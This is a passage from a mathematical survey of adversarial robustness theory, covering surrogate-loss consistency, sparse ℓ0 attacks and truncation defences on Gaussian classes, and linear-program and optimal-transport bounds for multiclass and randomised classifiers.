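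The counterexample, in which the two classes are identical, is unusual. Some losses are consistent without an attack but fail the condition above. Frank proved that, for distributions with densities, such a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The hinge loss is therefore adversarially consistent for two normal distributions of equal variance when the budget is less than half the distance between the means, but not for the uniform example at any positive budget. The distribution of photographs is unknown, so nobody can check this uniqueness directly for them.

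Consistency doesn't specify how closely one must minimise the surrogate. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank bounds the excess risk over R\* by a multiple of the excess surrogate risk over its own minimum. Suppose that after an optimal attack on the surrogate, the probability of label +1 is always at least α away from ½. The multiple is then

((3 + √5)/2) / (φ(0) − m(½ − α))

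where m(η) is the smallest average loss at a point where label +1 has probability η. For the hinge loss this is about 1.31/α. In the uniform example, suppose one moves the two halves apart so that the gap between them is at least 2ε. The attacker can then do no better than leave the inputs alone, so α is ¼ and the multiple is 5.24. A score whose adversarial hinge risk is within 0.01 of its minimum has a robust error within about 0.052 of R\*.

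If the labels come arbitrarily close to a tie but the optimal classifier is unique, a weaker bound holds, which depends on how much probability lies near the tie. For two normal distributions of equal variance, this bound weakens as the budget approaches half the distance between the means and fails when the budget reaches it.

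## Attacks on a few coordinates: erasing the label, 2021 onwards

The attacks on Gaussian classes described so far shift every input by a vector of limited length. An ℓ0 attacker can instead change up to k coordinates to any values. Swapping a few words in a text, altering a few features of a malicious program and putting a sticker on a camera lens are attacks of this kind. In 2021, Delgosha and colleagues worked out how much this attacker can harm the classification of two Gaussian classes, and described the result as the first proof of optimality for any model under an ℓ0 attack.

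Suppose the two classes are equally likely and an input has d coordinates with independent noise. Coordinate i is normal with mean yμ_i, where y is the label. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change how many coordinates the attacker must rewrite, so we can assume each has variance 1. Delgosha and colleagues also fix the sum of the μ_i² at 1, so the lowest error without an attack is Q(1) = 0.159, where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution.

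### One coordinate defeats a linear classifier

For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on these classes, some linear classifier is optimal, but no linear classifier does better than chance against an ℓ0 attack that can change one coordinate (k = 1). A linear classifier returns the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. If any weight w_j is nonzero, the attacker can choose x_j so that w_j·x_j outweighs all the other terms and has the wrong sign. This works on every input, so the robust error is 1. If all the weights are zero, the classifier always gives the same answer and is wrong half the time. The lowest robust error of any linear classifier is therefore ½, the value in the paper.

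Delgosha and colleagues overstate their result when they add that every piecewise linear classifier also fails completely, including any ReLU network. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). It can therefore sort its inputs and compute the truncated score described below, which the same paper proves robust. Linear classifiers fail because a single coordinate can move the score without limit, but a piecewise linear function can limit that effect.

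### Erasing the label from one coordinate

Take a single coordinate x with mean μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, and let φ be the standard normal density. The attacker keeps x with probability

min(1, φ(x + yμ)/φ(x − yμ))

and otherwise replaces it with a random number, for instance one drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The fraction compares the density of x under the wrong label with its density under the right one. If x already points to the wrong class, the attacker always keeps it. If x points to the right class, the attacker sometimes replaces it, and does so more often the stronger the evidence is.

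To check that this removes the label, multiply the density of x by the probability of keeping it. For class +1 the product is

φ(x − μ) · min(1, φ(x + μ)/φ(x − μ)) = min(φ(x − μ), φ(x + μ))

and for class −1 it is the same. The total probability of keeping x is the integral of this minimum, which is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two original densities. The attacker therefore replaces x with probability TV in both classes. If u is the density of the replacement values, the altered coordinate has density

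min(φ(x − μ), φ(x + μ)) + TV·u(x)

whichever label is correct, so it tells a classifier nothing.

For normal noise, TV = 2Φ(|μ|) − 1, or about 0.8|μ| when μ is small. The attacker has to replace the coordinate 68% of the time when the means are 1 and −1, but only 0.8% of the time when they are 0.01 and −0.01. With the smaller means, the attacker replaces a value of 1.5 with probability 3% if the label is +1, and never if it is −1.

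The 2021 paper prints this rule with the probabilities of keeping and replacing x swapped for the case where x points to the right class. The manuscript that Delgosha and colleagues prepared for a SIAM journal repeats the error, but its formula for the altered density is correct for the rule given here. With means of ±0.01, the printed rule would replace about half of all coordinates and still reveal the label, because nearly all remaining values outside the range from −1 to 1 would have the sign opposite to the label.

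### Ten thousand weak coordinates

With many coordinates, the attacker chooses a set A of them and applies the rule to each one independently. If this calls for more than k replacements, the attacker leaves the whole input unchanged. Let δ be the probability of that. The number of replacements doesn't depend on the label, so whenever the attack stays within budget, only the coordinates outside A carry information. Therefore

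R\* ≥ (1 − δ) · Q(s)

where s² is the sum of μ_i² over the coordinates outside A.

Suppose d = 10,000 and every μ_i is 0.01. The attacker replaces each coordinate with probability 0.00798, so erasing the label takes about 80 replacements on average (0.8% of the input), with a standard deviation of about 9. A budget of 125 replacements is five standard deviations above the average and is enough for all but about one input in a million. With that budget, no classifier's robust error is noticeably below ½, whereas the best classifier's error without an attack is 0.159.

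The paper's theorem is much less precise about the budget. It sets the budget at log d times the sum of |μ_i| over A, so that Markov's inequality is enough to control δ, and it subtracts 1/log d from the error. In this example, the budget is 921 and the bound is 0.39.

A small change to the rule halves the number of replacements. The attacker can make both classes follow the average of the two densities, (φ(x − μ) + φ(x + μ))/2. An input of class +1 keeps x with probability min(1, average/φ(x − μ)), and any replacement is drawn from the values where the average exceeds φ(x − μ). The rule for class −1 is the mirror image. Each class moves halfway towards the other, as in the pairing theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues, so the chance of replacement falls to TV/2. In the example, the attacker needs 40 replacements on average, and a budget of 65 is enough to raise the error almost to ½.

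### A classifier that trims its score

The classifier that matches this attack in the limit is FilTrun, short for filtration and truncation. Filtration discards some coordinates in advance. The classifier then computes w_i·x_i for each remaining coordinate, using the weights that would be best for those coordinates without an attack. Truncation removes the k largest and k smallest of these terms, and the classifier returns the sign of the sum of the rest. Huber's clipped test is similar, but it limits extreme terms instead of removing them.

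For example, suppose k = 1 and the terms are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, with a sum of 1.1. The attacker changes 0.5 to −1,000. Truncation removes −1,000 as the smallest term and 0.4 as the largest, which leaves 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2. The answer is still +1, although the score has lost its two largest terms.

In general, the attacker can remove at most the 2k largest terms from the original sum, k by overwriting them and another k because truncation removes the next largest. The proof sorts the terms in increasing order before and after the k changes. The new term in position k + i is at least as large as the old term in position i, because at most i − 1 unchanged terms and k changed ones can be smaller than that old term. The terms that survive truncation therefore sum to at least the original sum minus its 2k largest terms. Delgosha and colleagues prove a looser bound, that the score changes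 by at most 8k times the largest term.

If every mean is 1/√d, the largest term in the score is about √(2 log d)/√d. The score has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so losing 2k such terms has little effect when k is far below √(d/log d).

The bound that Delgosha and colleagues derive for FilTrun is

R ≤ 1/√(2 log d) + Q( S − 16k·√(2 log d)·M/S )

Here S² is the sum of μ_i² over the coordinates the classifier keeps, and M is the largest |μ_i| among them. The first term accounts for the chance that some coordinate of the original input is unusually large. The fraction inside Q is the most the attacker can lower the score, divided by the score's standard deviation.

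### Giving up the best coordinates

With unequal means, the attacker must decide which coordinates to erase. Erasing coordinate i takes about 0.8|μ_i| replacements on average and removes μ_i² from the sum of squares that determines the error. The damage per replacement is proportional to |μ_i|, so the attacker should start with the most informative coordinates. FilTrun discards these same coordinates, while an ℓ∞ attack erases those with small |μ_i|.

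Suppose the coordinates are in decreasing order of |μ_i|, the first few account for a share c² of the sum of squares, and T is the sum of |μ_i| over those few. The two bounds are then:

- At a budget of T·log d, every classifier has a robust error of at least Q(√(1 − c²)) − 1/log d.
- At a budget of T/log d, FilTrun has a robust error of at most 1/√(2 log d) + Q(√(1 − c²) − 16√2/√((1 − c²)·log d)).

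As d grows, both errors approach Q(√(1 − c²)), the lowest error that a classifier seeing only the other coordinates can achieve without an attack. The budgets still differ by a factor of (log d)², but any positive power of d eventually outgrows that factor. Delgosha and colleagues therefore write the budget as k = d^α and compare only the exponents α, which agree in the limit.

To show why filtration matters, they give an example in which one coordinate has mean d^(−1/3) and all the others have means of order d^(−1/2). According to their bound, a classifier can neutralise budgets up to about d^(1/3) if it keeps the strong coordinate, and up to about d^(1/2) if it discards it. But this difference arises because the bound treats every term the attacker removes as if it were as large as the largest one. The strong coordinate's contribution to the score shrinks to zero as d grows, and counting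 the 2k largest terms at their actual sizes shows that truncation alone neutralises budgets up to about d^(1/2). Filtration becomes necessary when there are many strong coordinates.

### A sharp transition and a gradual decline

When all the means are equal and k = d^α, the optimal robust error tends to 0.159 if α < ½, the same as with no attacker, and to ½ if α > ½. For α < ½, there is no trade-off in the limit, because the truncated classifier is as good as the ordinary optimal one even without an attack.

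The jump appears because the exponent hides constant factors. If the budget is instead a fixed multiple of √d, the error rises gradually. With 10,000 coordinates and the version of the attack that needs fewer replacements, erasing a quarter, a half or three quarters of the coordinates takes about 10, 20 or 30 replacements on average. The lowest possible errors on the remaining coordinates are 0.193, 0.240 and 0.309.

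In another example from the paper, the decline is gradual even on the scale of exponents. The coordinates form n blocks of sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to 2^(n−1). Each block contributes 1/n to the sum of squares, spread evenly over its coordinates, so the small blocks contain a few strong coordinates and the large blocks many weak ones. The values of |μ_i| in a block of size b add up to √(b/n). Erasing the first m blocks therefore takes on the order of 2^(m/2) replacements, apart from factors that depend on n, which is about d^(m/(2n)). With a budget of d^α, the attacker can erase a share 2α of the blocks, and the limiting error is

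Q(√(1 − 2α)) for α up to ½

(The paper prints Q(1 − 2α) here, but its own theorem gives the square root.)

| Exponent α of the budget | Limiting optimal robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 0.25 | 0.240 |
| 0.4 | 0.327 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |

Filtration is necessary in this case, but it increases the error when nobody attacks. A classifier designed for a budget of d^0.25 discards half the blocks, so its error without an attack is 0.240.

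### How close the bounds are at d = 10,000

The proved upper bound is too loose to be useful for the example with 10,000 equal means. At k = 1, its first term is 0.233 and its second is Q(1 − 0.687) = 0.377. The sum is 0.610, which is higher than the error from guessing. At k = 0 the formula gives 0.392, although the true error is 0.159. Reducing the first term to 0.01 would require e^5000 coordinates, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The theorem establishes a match only in the limit, not for inputs of this size.

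Calculating the classifier's robust error directly gives useful numbers. For an input of class +1, the truncated classifier fails when the sum of the terms, excluding the 2k largest, is zero or negative. The table compares the truncated classifier with a majority vote, which returns the more common sign among the coordinates. The lower bounds come from the erasing attack that uses less of the budget, with the number of attacked coordinates chosen for each budget.

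| Budget k | Lower bound for every classifier | Truncated classifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Truncation works well at k = 1, where the published bound is far too pessimistic, but the majority vote does better from k = 5 upwards, and from k = 17 the truncated classifier is worse than guessing. The truncated classifier can lose the 2k largest of its 10,000 terms, which at k = 10 average more than three times the standard deviation of a single term, whereas a majority vote limits each coordinate to one vote. Clipping every coordinate at 1 and −1, following Huber, does better still at small budgets, with robust errors of about 0.21 at k = 5 and 0.25 at k = 10.

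The majority vote also locates the transition more precisely. In class +1, positive coordinates outnumber negative ones by 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and each rewritten coordinate can reduce the lead by 2. The vote therefore beats guessing until k reaches 40. The erasing attack that needs fewer replacements also needs 40 on average. Both numbers grow as 0.4√d, while the random variation in the number of replacements grows only as the fourth root of d. So for equal means and large d, the optimal robust error reaches ½ at about k = 0.4√d, with no logarithmic factor. When k is well below that value, the vote is not optimal, because its error is 0.21 even without an attack, regardless of d.

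### Correlated noise

The erasing attack treats each coordinate separately, which is enough only if the noise is independent. With correlated noise, a classifier can compare a coordinate with its neighbours and may detect a replacement or partly reconstruct the original value.

Delgosha and colleagues bound the error under correlated noise by comparing it with independent noise. They first rescale each coordinate to variance 1, which changes nothing for an ℓ0 attacker, and then show that adding noise can never lower the optimal robust error. The correlated noise equals independent noise of variance ζ plus more noise, where ζ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, so the lower bound for independent noise of variance ζ applies. This divides every mean in the formulas by √ζ, both in the budget and inside Q. (The printed theorem makes the change only in the budget.) If some coordinates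 are strongly correlated, ζ is close to zero and the bound is weak. Delgosha and colleagues left open how to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for correlated noise.

### Other noise distributions

The transition at √d doesn't depend on the noise being normal. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) studies inputs with coordinates x_i = yμ + z_i, where the z_i are independent draws from a known density f with mean zero. The paper sets μ = c/√d for a constant c, so that the ordinary error approaches a value strictly between 0 and ½ as d grows.

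Without an attack, the best classifier adds up the log-likelihood ratios log f(x_i − μ) − log f(x_i + μ) and returns the sign of the sum. For class +1, one can expand each ratio in powers of μ:

- The terms of order μ average zero, and by the central limit theorem their sum tends to a normal distribution with variance 4c²I.
- The terms of order μ² add up to 2c²I, by the law of large numbers.
- The remaining terms vanish as d grows.

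Here I is the Fisher information, the integral of f′(z)²/f(z), which measures how strongly a small shift changes the density. The sum is negative with limiting probability Q(2c²I/√(4c²I)), so the ordinary error tends to

Q(c√I)

The attack uses a maximal coupling, which pairs a draw X₊ from class +1 with a draw X₋ from class −1 so that they are equal as often as possible. Given a coordinate of the real input, the attacker draws its partner from the other class. If the two are equal, the attacker keeps the value, and otherwise replaces it with 0. The result depends on the pair but not on which member was the real input, so it contains no information about the label. For normal noise, the attacker keeps values by the same rule as before, but replaces the others with 0 instead of the random number.

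The chance of replacement is at most TV. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities. For a shift of order 1/√d, this divergence is of order 1/d, so TV is at most of order 1/√d and the attacker needs on the order of √d replacements across all d coordinates. If the budget exceeds d^(1/2+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, the attack almost always stays within budget and the optimal robust error tends to ½.

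For budgets below d^(1/2−ε), the matching classifier removes the k largest and k smallest log-likelihood ratios and adds the rest. Its robust error tends to Q(c√I), the same limit as without an attack. It needs no filtration because all coordinates are equally informative.

The theorem requires f to be positive everywhere and three times continuously differentiable, with limits on how fast the derivatives of log f can grow. Delgosha and colleagues verify these conditions for densities proportional to exp(−p(z)), where p is a polynomial of even degree with a positive leading coefficient. Uniform noise violates them because its density is zero outside an interval, so a single value outside the range of one class would reveal the label.

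For example, noise with density proportional to exp(−z⁴), rescaled to variance 1, has Fisher information of about 1.37, compared with 1 for normal noise. When c = 1, the ordinary error therefore tends to 0.121 instead of 0.159, yet the label is easier to erase. With the same c and 10,000 coordinates, the coupling attack needs about 64 replacements on average instead of 80. The number of replacements depends on the height of the density at its centre, which is lower here than for normal noise.

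The conference version by Delgosha and colleagues distinguishes this problem from Byzantine attacks in distributed hypothesis testing. A Byzantine attacker controls a fraction of the sensors and makes them report values from a different distribution, whereas an ℓ0 attacker changes the observed values themselves.

### Learning the weights

Filtration requires choosing among all subsets of the coordinates, which is impractical when there are many. Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, removed this step. They kept truncation but chose the weights that minimise the robust error, so a vulnerable coordinate can receive a weight of zero. For Gaussian classes with independent noise, they proved that the best truncated linear classifier and the best classifier of any kind tolerate budgets whose exponents agree for a given robust error,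 up to corrections that vanish as d grows. The proof uses the lower bound from the label-erasing attack.

The weights in that theorem depend on knowing the distribution. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, asked what happens if one instead picks the weights with the lowest robust error on n training examples. For any distribution of inputs and two labels, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk over the best truncated linear classifier is at most

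C·√( (d/n) · log( (en/d)·(B(d, 2k) + B(d, 2)) ) ) + 5·√( 2 log(8/δ)/n )

where C is an unspecified constant and B(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j coordinates out of d. The logarithm grows roughly like k·log d, so the number of examples must be large compared with d·k·log d.

The proof is difficult because sorting makes the score a complicated function of the weights. Delgosha and colleagues encode the sign of the truncated score using the signs of finitely many ordinary weighted sums, for which standard counting results exist. They then separately treat the range of scores the attacker can produce.

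For images of two handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 12,000 training images and k = 12, the first square root is about 2.7. The guarantee is therefore uninformative at this sample size unless C is below about 0.4. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum and uses the worst possible attack on every example, and neither is easy under an ℓ0 attack.

### Truncation in neural networks

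Beliaev and colleagues also put truncation in front of image classifiers. Their model multiplies each input coordinate by a learned weight, sets the k largest and k smallest products to zero and passes the result to an ordinary network. It doesn't sum the products, so a convolutional network can still use their positions. With inputs 1, −1 and 2, weights 3, −2 and −1, and k = 1, the products are 3, 2 and −2, and the ordinary network receives 0, 2 and 0.

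The defence combines truncation with adversarial training. The attack, Sparse-RS, is a random search over pixels that needs only the network's output scores. The tests used 100 images each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Truncation and adversarial training each helped on their own, but combining them worked much better. Truncation increased prediction time by less than 25% and, on MNIST, lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2%. An earlier defence called Analysis by Synthesis, which fits a separate generative model to each class, was more than 1,000 times slower.

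The clearest support for the theory comes from a test in which Beliaev and colleagues let the attack set pixels to any value between −50 and 50, instead of the normal 0 to 1. On all 100 images, changing a few pixels was then enough to fool the undefended network, the network with adversarial training alone, and Analysis by Synthesis. Truncated networks with adversarial training kept their accuracy until the number of changed pixels was well above k.

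However, the truncated networks with k = 50 appeared more accurate against this attack than against the one restricted to normal pixel values. True robust accuracy cannot rise when the attacker gains options, so the search must have missed successful attacks. Beliaev and colleagues attribute this to the larger search space.

An attack on 12 pixels, using normal pixel values and a more thorough search of 10,000 queries and five restarts, reduced the best network's accuracy to 50% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. These figures come from 100 images, so their standard error is about 5 percentage points. Against a different attack not used in training, truncation improved on adversarial training alone for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so an altered pixel doesn't stand out as an extreme value.

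None of these tests used an attack designed to defeat truncation. Beliaev and colleagues argue that such an attack would add little because Sparse-RS already caused many errors, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knows the weights could choose changes small enough to escape removal. The attacker in the theorem knows the weights, so the measured accuracies may be well above the networks' true robust accuracy.

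Later work has improved adversarial training without using truncation. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results for attacks on 10 pixels in images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under the combined attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step training (sTRADES) | 70.9% | 50.2% | 5 h 10 min |
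| The same with the paper's changes | 63.8% | 55.3% | 5 h 40 min |
| One-step training with loss smoothing | 65.0% | 52.3% | 1 h 26 min |

These figures are not directly comparable with those for truncated networks, because the data, the network and the attacks differ. But they show that a network without truncation can keep much of its accuracy when pixel values are limited.

Such results depend heavily on the choice of attack. Two gradient-based attacks left another network in the same comparison with accuracies of 56.8% and 58.0%, while Sparse-RS, which uses random search, reduced its accuracy to 41.6%. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced an attack that uses the gradient to suggest pixel changes and the loss to decide which to accept.

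## More than two classes and other losses, 2023 onwards

With two classes, the best attack makes pairs of inputs identical, and guessing is still right half the time. With three or more classes, an attacker may be able to make inputs from several classes identical, and then even the best guess is right less than half the time. Some patterns of conflicts among three or more classes also let a randomised classifier outperform every deterministic one.

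An example with three inputs shows both effects. Suppose u, v and w are equally likely, belong to three different classes and lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, any two of them conflict once the budget reaches 0.5, half the distance between them. All three conflict together once it reaches 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

| Budget | Inputs the attacker can make identical | Best deterministic error | Best randomised error |
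|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to just below 0.577 | Any two, but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.577 or more | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

At a budget of 0.55, a deterministic classifier can withstand attacks on only one of the three inputs. A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin between two inputs' labels at every point the attacker can reach from both. It is then right half the time on every input, provided the attacker can't predict the coin toss. At a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move all three inputs to the centre, where every classifier is wrong two times in three.

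### A linear program over conflicts

In the 2023 paper that also compared classifiers for three Gaussian classes in the plane, Dai, Ding and colleagues showed how to calculate such values for any finite set of inputs. They record the conflicts in a hypergraph, which is like a graph except that one line can join more than two points. Each point is an input, and each line joins inputs of different classes that the attacker can turn into the same input. A single input also counts as a conflict.

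Let p_j be the probability of input j, and let q_j be the probability that a randomised classifier gives the right label for j after the worst permitted change. If all the inputs in a conflict e can become the point z, the classifier's probabilities for their labels at z add up to at most 1. Since q_j is never more than the probability of j's label at z,

Σ q_j over all j in e ≤ 1, for every conflict e

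Conversely, any nonnegative numbers q_j that satisfy these constraints come from some classifier. At a point z, this classifier gives each label the largest q_j among the inputs with that label that can reach z. The inputs that supply these maxima have different labels and can all reach z, so they form a conflict and their values add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any label.

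The best accuracy under attack is therefore the value of a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities:

1 − R\* = max Σ p_j q_j, subject to q_j ≥ 0 and the constraint for every conflict

(From here on, R\* is the lowest robust error of any classifier, randomised or not.)

If the three corners of the triangle conflict only in pairs, adding the three constraints gives 2(q_u + q_v + q_w) ≤ 3, so their average is at most ½, which the coin-tossing classifier attains. If all three conflict together, q_u + q_v + q_w is at most 1 and the average is at most 1/3.

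For unequal probabilities, the best accuracy is max(p_u, p_v, p_w, ½) when the inputs conflict only in pairs, and max(p_u, p_v, p_w) when all three conflict together. The paper prints these maxima as the loss, but they are accuracies. The table gives the corresponding errors.

| Probabilities of u, v and w | Pairs only, deterministic | Pairs only, randomised | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
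| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If one input has at least half the probability, the best classifier always predicts that input's label, and neither randomising nor the three-way conflict makes a difference.

The program can be very large. Ten classes of 100 inputs each give more than 10²⁰ possible conflicts. Leaving out conflicts of more than m inputs removes constraints, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. Dai and colleagues showed that this bound is the exact optimum of a game that is easier for the classifier, because the attacker must also give it a list of m classes that includes the right one. In the triangle with a budget of 0.6 and m = 2, the classifier can always rule out one class, and the bound is ½ instead of 2/3.

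### The attack in the dual program

Every linear program of this kind has a dual with the same value, and here the dual describes the attack. It assigns each conflict e a weight z_e ≥ 0 so that, for every input j, the weights of the conflicts containing j add up to at least p_j. The dual's value is the smallest total weight that satisfies these constraints.

The attacker turns the weights into an attack by choosing, for each conflict, a point that all its inputs can reach. The attacker moves input j to the point for conflict e with probability at most z_e/p_j. For each input, these limits add up to at least 1, so the attacker can always assign it to a conflict. Among the inputs moved for conflict e, each class has total probability at most z_e, so no classifier can be right on more than that. Any classifier's total accuracy is therefore at most Σ z_e, and the Bayes error after the attack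 is at least 1 − Σ z_e. With the best weights, this bound equals R\*, and the attack and the best classifier form a saddle point.

In the triangle with pairwise conflicts, the best weights are 1/6 for each pair. The attacker sends each input to one of its two meeting points at random, and two classes are equally common at every meeting point. Pairing u with v and leaving w alone would force an error of only 1/3. If all three inputs conflict together, the best attack puts a weight of 1/3 on the three-way conflict and moves all three inputs to the centre.

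Sometimes the best weights cover an input by more than its probability. If inputs u, v and w have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and every pair conflicts, one optimal solution gives a weight of 0.4 to the pair u and v and 0.2 to the pair u and w. This covers v by 0.4 and w by 0.2, more than their probabilities. Complementary slackness, a standard fact about linear programs, then implies that q_v and q_w are zero for every optimal classifier, so the designer has to give up on both inputs completely.

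### When randomising helps

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better. Their randomised defence was 55% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. This is compatible with the theorem for two classes, because that theorem covers an attacker limited only by a budget, while their attacker is also penalised for changes. Dbouk and Shanbhag found in 2022 that the training methods for such random mixtures were inadequate.

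*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) showed that restricting the classifiers can also make randomising useful. Suppose there is one input, at the origin, and the designer may use only linear classifiers whose boundary is exactly ε away from it. The attacker can fool each of these classifiers, but only by moving the input to the single point where the boundary touches the ball of radius ε. Every classifier in the family therefore has a robust error of 1, while a random draw over all directions has a robust error of 0. A deterministic rule outside the family that always gives the right label would also have a robust error of 0.

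The robust error of a random mixture is the average robust error of its members minus the matching penny gap, which is Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' term for how much more often the attacker would succeed if it knew which member the designer had drawn. With two classes, the designer can always get the same benefit without randomness by enlarging the family. For example, for any random choice among several networks, some weighted vote of the same networks is at least as robust.

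With more classes, even an unrestricted designer can gain from randomising. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies when this happens. For a deterministic classifier, every q_j is 0 or 1, and the designer looks for the most probable set of inputs in which no two conflict. Conflicts among three or more inputs add no further constraint, because their members already conflict in pairs. They do matter for a randomised classifier, whose q_j can be fractions.

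They proved that for a given set of labelled inputs and a given budget, some choice of probabilities makes randomising useful exactly when at least one of these patterns occurs:

- Several inputs conflict in pairs but not all together, as in the triangle at a budget of 0.55.
- An odd ring of at least five inputs has conflicts only between neighbours, or has conflicts between all its inputs except neighbours.

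Neither pattern is possible with two classes, because three inputs cannot all conflict in pairs and two classes cannot alternate around an odd ring. With more classes, randomising can help only if one of the patterns is present, but its presence does not guarantee a gain for a given distribution. In the triangle with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, randomising brings no gain even though the three inputs conflict only in pairs.

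Five equally likely inputs of different classes at the corners of a regular pentagon form a ring if the budget lets only neighbours meet. A deterministic classifier can be safe on at most two of them, so its error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can lower the error to 1/2 by being right half the time on every input. It cannot do better on average, because each q_j appears in two of the five neighbour constraints.

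Against an ℓ∞ attack, only the ring patterns matter. The set of permitted changes to an input is a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, then all of them share a point, because the same is true of intervals in each coordinate. The triangle example therefore has no ℓ∞ version.

The gain from randomising can be large. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues placed one input of each of K classes at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. With an ℓ2 budget of 1/√2, every two inputs conflict, but no three do. The best deterministic error is 1 − 1/K and the best randomised error is ½, so with ten classes randomising lowers the error from 0.9 to 0.5. They also constructed examples for ℓ∞ attacks, with many inputs per class, in which the gain comes arbitrarily close to ½. The gain never reaches ½. With only the pairwise constraints, some optimal solution uses only the values 0, ½ and 1, and a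 deterministic classifier can be safe on all the inputs with value 1.

Given the list of conflicts, linear programming can find the best randomised error efficiently. Finding the best deterministic error is much harder in general, and deciding whether the gain is at least a given size is co-NP-complete. A lower bound from the linear program also holds for deterministic classifiers, but they may be unable to attain it.

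The advantage also depends on the attacker having only one try. If the classifier in the triangle tosses a new coin for every query and the attacker needs only one error, two tries give the attacker a ¾ chance of success. That is worse than the best deterministic classifier, which fails on 2/3 of the inputs however often the attacker tries.

### Groups of inputs and shared mass

The linear program applies to finitely many inputs. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, gave two equivalent forms that also work for continuous distributions.

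One of them describes where the attacker moves the classes. Let μ_i be the part of the distribution with label i, so that its total mass is the probability of class i, and let ν_i be what the attacker turns it into. At each point, the best classifier answers with the class that has the most mass there. Its accuracy is therefore the total mass of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every ν_i:

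1 − R\* = min λ(X), subject to λ ≥ ν_i for every class i

Here λ(X) is the total mass of λ, and the minimum is over all permitted attacks. The attacker tries to overlap the classes so that as little mass as possible covers them all. In the triangle with pairwise conflicts, λ has a mass of 1/6 at each of three meeting points, or 1/2 in total. When all three inputs can meet, λ has a mass of 1/3 at the centre. For two equally likely classes, λ(X) is (1 + TV)/2, which gives the earlier formula for the Bayes error.

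García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. The ordinary problem is to find a single distribution to which several others can be transported at the lowest total cost. Here λ need not have mass 1, and each class only has to be transported onto part of it.

The other form is multimarginal optimal transport, which groups draws from several distributions instead of pairing draws from two. The attacker divides the data into groups with at most one input from each class, such that the inputs in a group conflict. A classifier can be right about only one member of each group, so a group of k inputs costs it k − 1 errors. If m_k is the total mass of the groups of size k, with each group counted once, then

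R\* = max Σ (k − 1)·m_k

For the triangle, three pairs of mass 1/6 give an error of 1/2, and one group of three with mass 1/3 gives 2/3. Standard multimarginal problems need groups of a fixed size, so García Trillos and colleagues fill any empty places with a "ghost" element. The attacker never needs a group with more inputs than there are classes.

Larger groups can give a weaker bound. Suppose u, v and w conflict together, and each also conflicts with a partner of its own that conflicts with nothing else. If all six inputs are equally likely, grouping u, v and w leaves their partners ungrouped and gives a lower bound of 1/3 on the error. Pairing each of them with its partner raises the bound to 1/2.

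Both forms also cover an attacker who is penalised for changes, with the penalty added to the quantity that the attacker minimises. The game between attacker and classifier need not have an equilibrium when classifiers are deterministic, but García Trillos and colleagues allow randomised classifiers and prove that an equilibrium, or saddle point, exists. Solving the transport problem gives the optimal attack, and solving its dual gives the optimal classifier.

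With a hard budget, a tiny change to the data can change the optimum a lot. Kim and Kwon give an example in which inputs from three classes can meet at exactly one point, and moving one input slightly further away means it can no longer meet the other two. If the inputs are equally likely, the optimal robust error drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Kim and Kwon avoid such jumps by assuming a more regular cost. Under their assumptions, the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes.

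### Cross-entropy

Most networks output a probability for each class, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln v, where v is the probability given to the correct label. A bound on the error rate may give little information about cross-entropy, and vice versa. In 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the duality to every convex loss that is finite for all labels under at least one choice of probabilities.

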